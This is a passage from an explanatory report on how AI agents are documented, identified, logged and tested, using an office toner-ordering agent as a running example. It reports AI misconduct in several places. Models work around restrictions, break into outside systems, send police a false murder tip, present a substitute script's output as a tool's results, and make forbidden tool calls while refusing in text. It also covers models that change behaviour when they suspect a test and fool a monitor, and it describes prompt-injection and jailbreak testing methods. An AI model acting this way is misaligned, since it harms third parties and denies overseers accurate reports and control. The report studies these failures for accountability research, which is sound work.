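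Many suppliers leave the labels out. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools in July 2026 and found no labels on 26.0% of them. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and put all four labels on each. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no labels. In a smaller random sample, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of tools had no labels. Suppliers in that sample labelled either all of a server's tools or none of them, with 72 servers fully labelled and 122 unlabelled.

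The software that should read the labels mostly ignores them. Yao and colleagues examined the default settings of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to MCP tools. In 39 of them, labeling a tool as destructive made no difference. Seven of the 39 asked the user for approval even before ordinary tool calls, and the other 32 had no approval step.

The team then paired 25 of the applications with a sample of destructive tools. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure to 47.5%. The figure counts every application equally, regardless of popularity, so it doesn't measure the share of real destructive actions that run without approval.

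If every application followed MCP's cautious defaults and asked about any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, the 60.7% would fall to 5.4%. But applications would also ask unnecessarily much more often, in 82.6% of pairs with non-destructive tools, up from 32.5%. Accurate labels would therefore matter most on safe tools, where each one would remove a needless question.

### Proving which service sent a request

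When the toner agent opens a shop's website, the shop receives a web request, not the agent's A2A card or its tool labels. The request usually includes the name of the software that sent it, but Chan and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily copy such a name.

HTTP Message Signatures are much harder to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the format in 2024. It works as follows:

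1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. For each request, the operator's software uses the secret key to sign chosen parts of the request, such as the website's name, the page and the time.
3. The website uses the published key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered a signed part or used a different secret key.

Once a website has stored the published key, a check takes well under a millisecond, so this format is the best of those covered here for a website that has to answer immediately.

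A valid signature from ChatGPT Agent shows the shop that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not which customer is behind it or whether that customer wants to buy anything. It can't reveal a prompt injection either, because an agent following a malicious instruction signs its requests as usual. The signature is less specific than the ID that Chan and colleagues proposed. If one customer's agent keeps placing bad orders, the shop can complain to OpenAI or block all of OpenAI's agents, but it can't identify that agent from the signature alone.

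Operators have a reason not to sign their agents' requests. A shop that doesn't want agents can block every signed request, while an agent that looks like an ordinary browser may get through. Disputes over agents that don't identify themselves have already reached the courts. Websites could make signing more attractive by giving identified agents better access, perhaps by letting them make more requests or skip CAPTCHAs.

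### Claims from outsiders and rules for the agent

An HTTP signature identifies a service but doesn't show whether anyone has tested it. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes an index of agents, called NANDA, that would link to such information. Each agent would have a signed record of at most 120 bytes, with links to a longer document called AgentFacts. AgentFacts lists the agent's capabilities, addresses and ways to log in, and can include evaluations by outsiders. The provider can update it as often as necessary, while the index stays small and rarely changes.

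According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), recognised authorities must sign the claims in AgentFacts, including audit results. These signed credentials often expire in less than five minutes, and software can check whether an authority has revoked one. For the toner agent, an accounting firm might sign a claim that it had tested the $100 limit on a given date. A payment service could check the firm's signature and reject the agent if the firm had revoked the claim.

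This improves on an A2A Agent Card, on which a provider can vouch for itself. But the payment service still has to know whether the accounting firm does careful work and who paid for the test. A short expiry date only partly solves the problem of outdated claims, because the firm's software could renew a credential every five minutes for a year without anyone repeating the test.

Chan and colleagues consider a more demanding version, in which a trusted outsider checks a running agent's history for prompt injection and adds a certificate to the agent's ID. This would give a shop much more recent evidence, but it would also let the outsider read everything the agent had done, including the office's mail.

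*Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a machine-readable format, intended mainly for the agent's own harness. A Policy Card sets out what an agent may do, what it must not do and what evidence it must keep. The toner agent's card might allow orders of up to $100 from approved shops, require approval for any others, and require the agent to keep each receipt. The harness could then stop an order that broke a rule, and an auditor could check the agent's action records against the rules.

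These rules, like a spending limit written into the agent's instructions, are reliable only if software outside the model enforces them. A shop that received the card would need to know whether such software was in place, but couldn't tell from the rules alone.

### How many agents publish any of this

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes growing business use in the protocol's first year, but public A2A Agent Cards are rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains in 2026 and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

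The scan must have missed some cards. Companies may use A2A only on internal networks, or put the card on a subdomain the scan didn't visit. The team also accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, which probably excluded some in the older format. Even if there were ten times as many cards as the scan found, a typical shop or agent would almost never come across one.

API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports a search of its catalogue of services that other software can connect to, which found agent cards for 65 of 22,341 entries. Software that follows the standard could read only ten of the 65. Others had information in the wrong form or were missing from the standard address. API Evangelist attributes this to companies getting no notice when their cards are faulty. Companies with better technical practices were more likely to have a faulty card, because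 they had published early and had heard nothing since.

In the AI Agent Index, six of the 30 agents supported A2A and 20 supported MCP. Seven published a stable identifier that websites could use to recognise their requests, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. These figures are from the end of 2025, so they may be low by now. A likely reason more agents supported MCP than published identifiers is that MCP lets a developer's agent do more, whereas an identifier mostly benefits the websites the agent visits.

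Websites could change this incentive. Chan and colleagues compare IDs with HTTPS, the technology that lets a browser confirm which site it has reached. No central authority required HTTPS, but browsers encouraged websites to adopt it by warning visitors about sites without it. Payment services could similarly refuse large purchases from agents with no ID. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, such a requirement would probably be easiest for services that deal only with agents. A toner shop also has human customers, so it must know that a visitor is an agent before it can ask for an ID.

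### A signature proves origin, not truth

Chan and colleagues give four conditions for trusting an ID. It must arrive unchanged, come from its stated author and belong to the agent that presents it, and the reader must trust that author. Cryptography can help with the first three. Even if an ID meets all four conditions, its author may have made a mistake. For example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card. An ID for one of those versions could have included a genuine link to an outdated document.

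The same limit applies to a signed A2A Agent Card. The provider's software puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter, and then signs it. Changing the text afterwards makes the signature invalid. Ghumare stresses that a caller must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. If the toner agent's description includes "Always asks before paying," a valid signature shows that the builder published that sentence, but the agent may still pay without asking.

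False descriptions are common, whether or not they are deliberate. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93% of tools. Of the 2,214 servers in the study, 35% had at least one such tool. Signatures would not have corrected these descriptions, but they would have tied each one to a supplier. Because 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.30% of the mismatches, this could help buyers keep track of the worst suppliers and avoid them.

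A signature also doesn't settle who is responsible for what an agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. If the toner agent orders 50 cartridges by mistake, the shop may be able to trace the builder through the signature. But the office supplied the payment card and chose the spending limit, and the signature includes neither the office's name nor its agreement with the builder.

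## Reports of what agents have done

If the toner agent orders 50 cartridges by mistake, the office will want to know what the colleague asked for by email, what the agent read on the shop's page and which limits the bank checked. An agent card or a signing key doesn't record any of this, because both were created before the order. Some researchers conclude that the most useful document about an agent is an account of what it has done.

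Nobody can list all of an agent's uses in advance, so a description written before release will miss some of what the agent does. Records of its actions can include what the description missed, and they also provide figures that the description can't. Suppose the toner agent places 60 orders in a year and gets three wrong, at a cost of $40 each. The average loss is 3 × $40 / 60 = $2 an order, which the office manager could not have worked out from Google's model card.

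An agent's past conduct is a limited guide to its future conduct, though. With three errors in 60 orders, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 14%. If the builder switches to each new Flash model when Google releases it, the year's records cover several different agents.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents*, an earlier paper by Chan and others, assesses three ways of learning what agents do. Identifiers show which agent is involved in an interaction. They can cover actions such as cancelling a booking, which can't carry a watermark the way an AI-made picture or paragraph can. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop some of them. Activity logs store the actions for later. When version 2.0 of the toner agent paid twice, a monitor might have blocked the second payment, and the bookkeeper could have used a log to see why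 there were two.

More intrusive versions of each measure generally provide more information. A log entry such as "email sent to supplier, 10:42" protects the sender's privacy but can't settle a dispute over what the email promised. The paper also calls for logs to capture an agent's interactions with other agents and effects that appear late or in many places. A wrong ledger entry, for instance, might cause no trouble until the company files its taxes.

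*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design an agent to record its activities automatically and in detail, whereas an employee has to remember to write down the reasons for a purchase. But it also warns that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring to be effective.

The idea of updating a system's documentation after its release predates today's agents. In 2022, Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards for their actions. Designers would record what they had told the system to optimise and what they expected to happen, then update the report as they saw how the system behaved in use. The toner agent may not learn while in use, but its model and tools change, so its documents also need updating.

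Ezell and colleagues (2025) asked what investigators need after something has gone wrong. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), their answer is activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about its tools. In the case of the double payment, the logs would show that the second payment followed a timeout. The documentation would show that version 2.0 didn't look for an order confirmation before trying again. With access to the agent, an investigator could repeat the timeout, and information about the shop's checkout would show whether it treats a repeated request as a new order. The builder has most of this evidence, but only the shop has the information about its checkout.

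### Keeping the runs behind a score

Developers already produce detailed records when they test agents, but they usually publish only a score. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, propose publishing the records too. A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task. A rollout card preserves the task and its setting, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results of those calls, any files the agent made, and the timing. It also records how the run ended, including crashes and cancellations.

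The publisher attaches the reporting rule, the procedure that turns a set of runs into a score. Each rule has a "drops manifest", a list of what the rule leaves out. For a rule based only on final answers, the manifest would include tool calls. If privacy or a licence prevents the publisher from releasing part of a run, the publisher states on the card what is missing and why.

Reporting rules matter because an agent's success rate depends on which runs the developer counts. Suppose a developer tests the toner agent on 1,000 orders, of which 950 go right, 30 go wrong and 20 crash before the agent buys anything. The success rate is 95.0% if the crashes count as failures and 950 / 980 = 96.9% if the developer leaves them out. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular software projects for training and testing agents and models, and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped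 runs next to the main score.

They also took published results and scored them again under different rules, without running any agent a second time.

| Benchmark | What stayed the same | What changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Competition entries | Whether beating the median is enough, or only a gold medal counts | 34.2% fell to 13.3% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Records of tool calls | Whether the grader checks the final database or the calls themselves | 16.9 percentage points |
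| BrowseComp (web research) | Answers | Whether fixed rules or a language model judges them | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Two agents' repairs | Whether a missing repair counts as a failure | The gap between the agents fell from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Answers | How software extracts the answer from the text | 1.0 point |

The largest change is the least surprising, since fewer entries always win gold than beat the median. The τ-bench result is more troubling because both graders are supposed to measure whether the agent handled the customer's request properly, yet switching between them reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are old, but a buyer comparing two current agents could be misled in the same way. The rule made little difference for GPQA, where each answer is a single choice.

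Researchers can also use preserved runs to answer questions that the original testers didn't report on. The GAP benchmark includes records of whether agents refused harmful requests in writing and which tools they used. Masters and colleagues found that 1,002 of 4,855 responses with safe text (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those, the agent visibly refused the request and made the call anyway. Anyone who saved only the written replies would have missed all 1,002 cases. The general problem was apparently already known, since the original GAP paper is subtitled "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety in LLM agents". The benchmark consists of deliberately difficult cases, so the 20.6% doesn't show how often this happens in an office.

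In another set of records, from teams of agents writing software, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), compared with 11,586 for the median successful run. A company might use this pattern to flag unusually long runs. But hard tasks probably take longer and fail more often, so cutting runs short wouldn't necessarily improve the results.

Masters and colleagues chose these examples because the public records were good enough to reuse. They found that most public releases preserve only final outputs. Rollout cards cover test runs, but an agent's most consequential mistakes may happen outside them.

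### A false tip to the police

Anthropic now publishes some accounts of its models' misbehaviour between system card releases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

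In an automated test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic said the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The prohibitions were sensible, but they didn't explicitly cover the false tip that the model sent. One could argue that a false murder tip is destructive, but the model evidently didn't treat it that way. A longer list would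 have helped in this case, but the next agent might do something else that isn't on it.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The public learned of it two days later. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has identified as minimal, while the police called the delay "unacceptable". Both views are reasonable. The tip did no known damage, but only because a spam filter caught it, and a less obvious fake could have taken up weeks of detectives' time by September.

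Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 nine months before the incident, so the model's system card couldn't have described it. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping, though this explanation fits the false tip poorly because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had already documented this general tendency in models that worked around broken permission checks. The October report added that the incident happened on real government websites during an ordinary form-filling task, and it identified the exact gap in the instructions. A company that lets its own agent fill in forms can act on those details more easily than on a general warning about persistence.

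On September 9, Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Earlier system cards had understated the problem, describing milder forms of the same recklessness. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

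The company also corrected its first account. In July it had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later restarted the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It could run these experiments only because it had kept the full transcripts, and it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check the analysis.

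### What public documents leave out

People may have no way to correct an agent's mistake even when the log of its actions is complete. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They looked for evidence of how agents act and what people can do about an action before or after it happens. The table shows six of the features they coded.

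| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable | Clear in the 17 non-research sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 9 |
| Where it pauses before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 | 1 |
| Whether an independent checker reviews the result | 4 | 36 | 23 | 1 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
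| How a person can contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 | 1 |

The large difference between the top two rows and the rest has several possible causes. Shi and DiFranzo picked the documents by hand and included only those that described at least one mechanism through which an agent acts, so the high count for tools partly results from the selection. Most of the documents are also research papers, and researchers introducing a benchmark have little reason to explain how customers can appeal. One person did the main coding, and no second coder checked how reproducible the judgements were.

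The rules for a "clear" entry were also strict. A retry didn't count as recovery, and a feedback form without a documented review process didn't count as a way to contest an action. Another 38 documents covered recovery in part, often by mentioning rollback without saying which effects it could reverse. The counts therefore don't measure how many agents lack these features. They do suggest that documents often mention correcting mistakes without explaining how to get one fixed.

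The only clear entry for contesting an action came from general work on AI design, not from a document about a working agent. This is a particular problem for third parties. A supplier who receives a strange email from the toner agent, unlike the office manager, can't open the agent's log. Shi and DiFranzo warn that better logging can replace accountability when nobody gains the power to stop an action or get a remedy.

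### A record of one toner order

Shi and DiFranzo suggest following an action through seven stages, from the permission that allowed it to the means of challenging it. In an invented example, the record would show that on October 12 the agent bought a toner cartridge that didn't fit the second-floor printer.

| Stage | Entry for order TA-0583 | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The office manager lets the agent reorder supplies when staff ask, for up to $100 an order from approved shops. A colleague asked at 9:14. | Harness settings, mail system |
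| Action | At 9:17 the agent bought one cartridge for $84. It was running harness version 2.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. | Harness, shop's receipt |
| Trace | The agent read the email, opened two product pages and chose a cartridge listed for a similar printer. | Harness |
| Checkpoint | The bank checked the shop and the price before paying. No person approved the order. | Bank |
| Validation | The ledger entry matches the payment. Nothing checked that the cartridge fits the printer. | Ledger software |
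| Recovery | The office can return the cartridge until November 11, and the bookkeeper can correct the ledger. | Shop's terms |
| Contestation | Anyone affected can write to the address on the order, quoting TA-0583. The office manager must reply within five working days. | Office policy |

The record shows that every control worked, but all of them concerned money. A simple check of each cartridge against a list of the office's printers could catch the same mistake next time. A log of tool calls alone would have shown the purchase, but not that no one had checked the fit or that the office had until November 11 to return the cartridge.

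The third column matters because an agent's own summary is weak evidence. ChatGPT Agent once failed to install a tool, used substitute scripts instead, and presented their output as the tool's results. In this record, the bank and the shop can confirm the payment without relying on the agent. For the same reason, Shi and DiFranzo don't automatically count a second call to the same model as an independent check.

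Not everyone should see the whole record. The shop needs the order number, the name of the responsible company and a way to complain, but it should not see the colleague's email. Shi and DiFranzo recommend preparing different views for different readers, all with the same identifier, so that the shop and the office manager can be sure they are discussing the same order.

### Privacy, selective release and volume

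An agent's records also contain information about the people around it. The toner agent's log would show who asked for supplies and when, and an agent with access to a whole mailbox would record far more. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can increase surveillance at work and provoke resistance. *Visibility into AI Agents* also raises concerns about the concentration of power. If a few companies host most agents and keep the logs, they could learn a great deal about their customers' business.

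*Large Language Model Safety* (2024) mentions letting users delete logs after a certain period to protect privacy. But people can take a long time to discover a problem. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, and it didn't find one of the break-ins, which happened in January 2026, until August. Deleting everything after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence in both cases. A better compromise might be to keep the bare facts of each consequential action for a year or more, and delete the content of messages sooner unless somebody disputes the action. For the false tip, this would have preserved the record that Claude submitted a form to the police, who still had the text.

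Selective release is harder to deal with because outsiders can't see what a company has left out. Anthropic didn't name the organisations in its October report, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case. These are good reasons, but other people had to fill in the gaps. The Philadelphia police identified themselves. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. The department processed none of them.

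A drops manifest lists what is missing from a published set of runs, but a company can still choose not to publish a set. Legal duties to report incidents limit that choice in some serious cases. Independent investigators can help with the rest if they get enough access. For the September incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that lets METR, a group that evaluates AI models, read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This is a much stronger check than reading the company's own report, but it also depends on the company's consent.

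Outside testers can also find problems on their own. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). That rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers' agents, which work under very different conditions. There were few enough runs for a small team to read every one. The institute published its findings on August 4, more than two months before Anthropic's own detailed analysis.

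Anthropic has too many transcripts for people to review by hand. Its first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that should have been included. The second covered roughly 481 million, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of those for closer review. At one minute each, reading them would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude read them instead. This is probably the only practical method at that scale, but it has a weakness. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the known incidents, it found that one type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model insisted that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action while it is happening, reliably caught these behaviours.

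The office with the toner agent has a much easier task. The agent places five orders a month, so the manager can read every record and compare it with the bank statement in a few minutes.

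## Do tests of a model show how an agent built on it will behave?

Before the toner agent places its first order, the office manager has no past orders to review. The best available evidence of how the agent will behave is Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model it uses, but nobody has tested that model inside this agent. How useful those tests are depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model.

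People who favor documenting the model expect most of its test results to hold for agents built on it. On this view, a model that refuses harmful requests and ignores malicious text in the developer's tests should keep doing so in any product, so one thorough system card can serve thousands of products. Others favor documenting each agent because they expect the results to change with the harness. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. If that is right, each agent needs its own evidence of safety.

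There is also a position in between. Suppose the failure rate of an agent is

F = A + M + H + I

where A is the average for all agents, M is how far this model departs from the average, and H is how far this harness does. I is the interaction, meaning whatever is peculiar to this model in this harness. If H and I are both close to zero, the model's card is enough. If only I is close to zero, a builder could add the harness's published effect to the model's published score, and ten models and 20 harnesses would need about 30 sets of tests. If I is large, all 200 combinations need testing.

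### One model in several harnesses

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model's test results carry over to agents built on it. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks and scored 60,112 answers under a plan registered in advance. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. Two of these, a multi-agent harness and ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, each lowered the safety scores by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat any change within two points as equivalent to no change.

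The third harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model and then merges the answers. It lowered scores by 7.3 points, or about one extra bad answer in every 14. This seems to be mainly because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options, so most of the calls answered a different kind of question. In a follow-up, Gringras used a harness that passed on the whole question, and the effect almost vanished. When the questions had options, models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the harness. When the questions had no options, models gave 837 good answers with the harness and 843 without it.

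However, these averages hide some large changes. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These changes nearly cancel out in an average, but the interaction term measures them. The benchmarks also consist of questions, so they don't test how a model acts, such as how it uses a payment card.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) got much less reassuring results in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first without a harness and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. The table shows the change in the failure rate, in percentage points, when they added a harness without changing the request.

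| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

With 50 requests, each request counts for two percentage points, so small changes mean little. The large changes are hard to dismiss, though. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests by itself and on 72% inside DrugAgent. A card that accurately reported the model's 2% would have been badly misleading about the agent.

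GPT-6-Luna's refusals held up in all five harnesses, which might mean that newer models refuse more robustly. But Lee and colleagues then tried an automated attack that rewords a request based on the model's earlier answers. It succeeded on 2% of requests when GPT-6-Luna ran without a harness, and on 8% to 30% when it ran in one. They ran this attack only once because of the cost, and they don't yet know which parts of the harnesses are responsible for the increase.

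More offices need an agent to follow company rules than to refuse chemistry requests. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases involving banks' rules of conduct. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of the cases correctly in a harness with a reviewer, but only 82.1% in one where it had to search for the policy. For DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, the choice of harness made no detectable difference. The test of whether the harness's effect depends on the model gave *p* = 0.07, which the paper calls suggestive. If the toner agent's builder moved the purchasing rules from the agent's instructions to a searchable folder, compliance might drop sharply or not at all, and the builder couldn't tell from Google's card which to expect.

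Results for deliberate attacks vary even more. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the harness altered the rate of successful attacks on the same model more than fourfold. The ranking of the models also changed, with GLM-5.2 doing best in one harness and MiniMax M3 in two others. The safest model in one harness may therefore not be the safest in the harness a buyer uses.

The model still matters. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol inside Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Both passed 97.2% of the competence tasks, but their rates of harm in the matching safety tests differed by 39.3 percentage points. The same benchmark found that the choice of harness affects stronger models more than weaker ones. GPT-6-Luna's steady refusals don't fit this pattern well, but the finding is a reason not to assume that better models will make the harness irrelevant.

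Ordinary success rates also vary with the harness. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a comparison by Starace in which the same model's score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, differed by up to 28 points between harnesses. That gap is larger than most of the improvements developers announce with a new model.

### Attacking the model by itself

Despite results like these, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) make a good case in *Breaking Agent Backbones* for testing a model separately from its harness. The team, mostly from the security firm Lakera, wanted developers to be able to compare models without building a complete agent around each one.

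Their method works because a language model keeps nothing between calls, so its only information about the job is the text it receives in each call. Testers can therefore stop an agent at a dangerous point, save the text, insert an attack, and see what different models would do next. Bazinska and colleagues call the saved text with the attack a threat snapshot. One for the toner agent might contain its instructions, the colleague's email, and a shop's page with a hidden instruction to send the card number elsewhere.

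The researchers built snapshots of ten imaginary agents, each at three levels of defence: brief instructions; stricter instructions, with more harmless material around the attack where relevant; and brief instructions plus a second call to the same model as a judge. In an online game, 947 people produced 194,331 different attacks on these agents, of which 10,935 worked. The researchers then tested 34 models with the 210 strongest attacks, trying each attack five times at each level of defence, for a total of 3,150 attempts per model.

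Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model at each level. Reasoning before answering generally improved security, except in the smallest models. Size by itself made no meaningful difference, so a builder has no reason to pay for a larger model for security alone.

The best model stayed the best at every level, which suggests that some resistance to attack comes from the model itself. *HarnessRisk* found the opposite, but the two results are compatible because whole harnesses differ in much more than what Bazinska and colleagues changed. They varied the instructions and added a self-check, but kept the agent's tools and the moment of the attack the same.

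A snapshot also covers only one step in a longer chain. As a rough model, the risk that an order goes wrong through prompt injection is

R = *e* × *v* × *b*

where *e* is the chance that the agent encounters an attack, *v* is the chance that the model obeys it, and *b* is the chance that nothing else stops the resulting action. Bazinska and colleagues measure something close to *v* for very strong attacks. They acknowledge that their method can't show how likely an agent is to come across a poisoned document in the first place.

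Suppose *v* is 5%. An agent that visits only approved shops might encounter an attack in one order out of 1,000, and a limit at the bank might block nine out of ten of the bad payments. That gives five losses per million orders. Another agent built on the same model might search the whole web, encounter an attack in one order out of 100, and have no bank limit to block bad payments. That gives 500 losses per million orders, a hundred times as many, although the model card is the same for both.

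The last factor can matter more than the model. *SecureGARD* (2026) tested five models with the same safeguard, which runs outside the model and controls the agent's use of tools. None of the prompt injections in the test set succeeded against any of the models, while their success rates on legitimate tasks ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%. The safeguard's designers ran the test on a fixed set of attacks, so a determined attacker might still find a way through. But a builder with a control like this, or a firm limit at the bank, has less reason to worry about small differences between models. Safeguards also affect how to interpret system cards. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 without its production safeguards, so those results are closer to *v* than to *R*.

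### One agent or a team of nine

Builders increasingly divide a job among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight coders), all running on the same Claude model. They repeated most set-ups about 30 times with each of five models.

One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 a patient, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. It couldn't do both, because in a test set of 100 patients with 28 cases, catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which exceeds the budget. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the researchers recorded the choice.

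| Model | Change in sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |

For Mythos Preview, the drop amounts to 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. Stronger models did not consistently make worse teams, however. On a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a model's team did on one task did not help predict how it did on the other.

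Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams ran the finished software on real data, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem less often than single agents did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. That figure calls for some caution because another Claude model labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's outcome before it began labelling, though it had to support every label with a quotation. For the recommender, the same explanation held up consistently only with Opus 4.7.

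Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. Both measures are features of the harness, so a model card would not cover them.

Gringras's multi-agent harness made almost no difference to safety, which seems to conflict with the 59-point drop that Srinivasan and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Gringras's models answered benchmark questions, while Srinivasan and colleagues assigned each coder one module out of eight. If the toner agent's builder split it into one agent that reads requests, one that buys and one that keeps the ledger, each could do its own part correctly without any of them checking that the cartridge fits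 the printer.

### When the model suspects a test

The comparisons so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as at work. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that casts doubt on this. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

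A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic examined its models' internal states for signs that they did act on it, as described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the evidence suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know which way to correct the test results.

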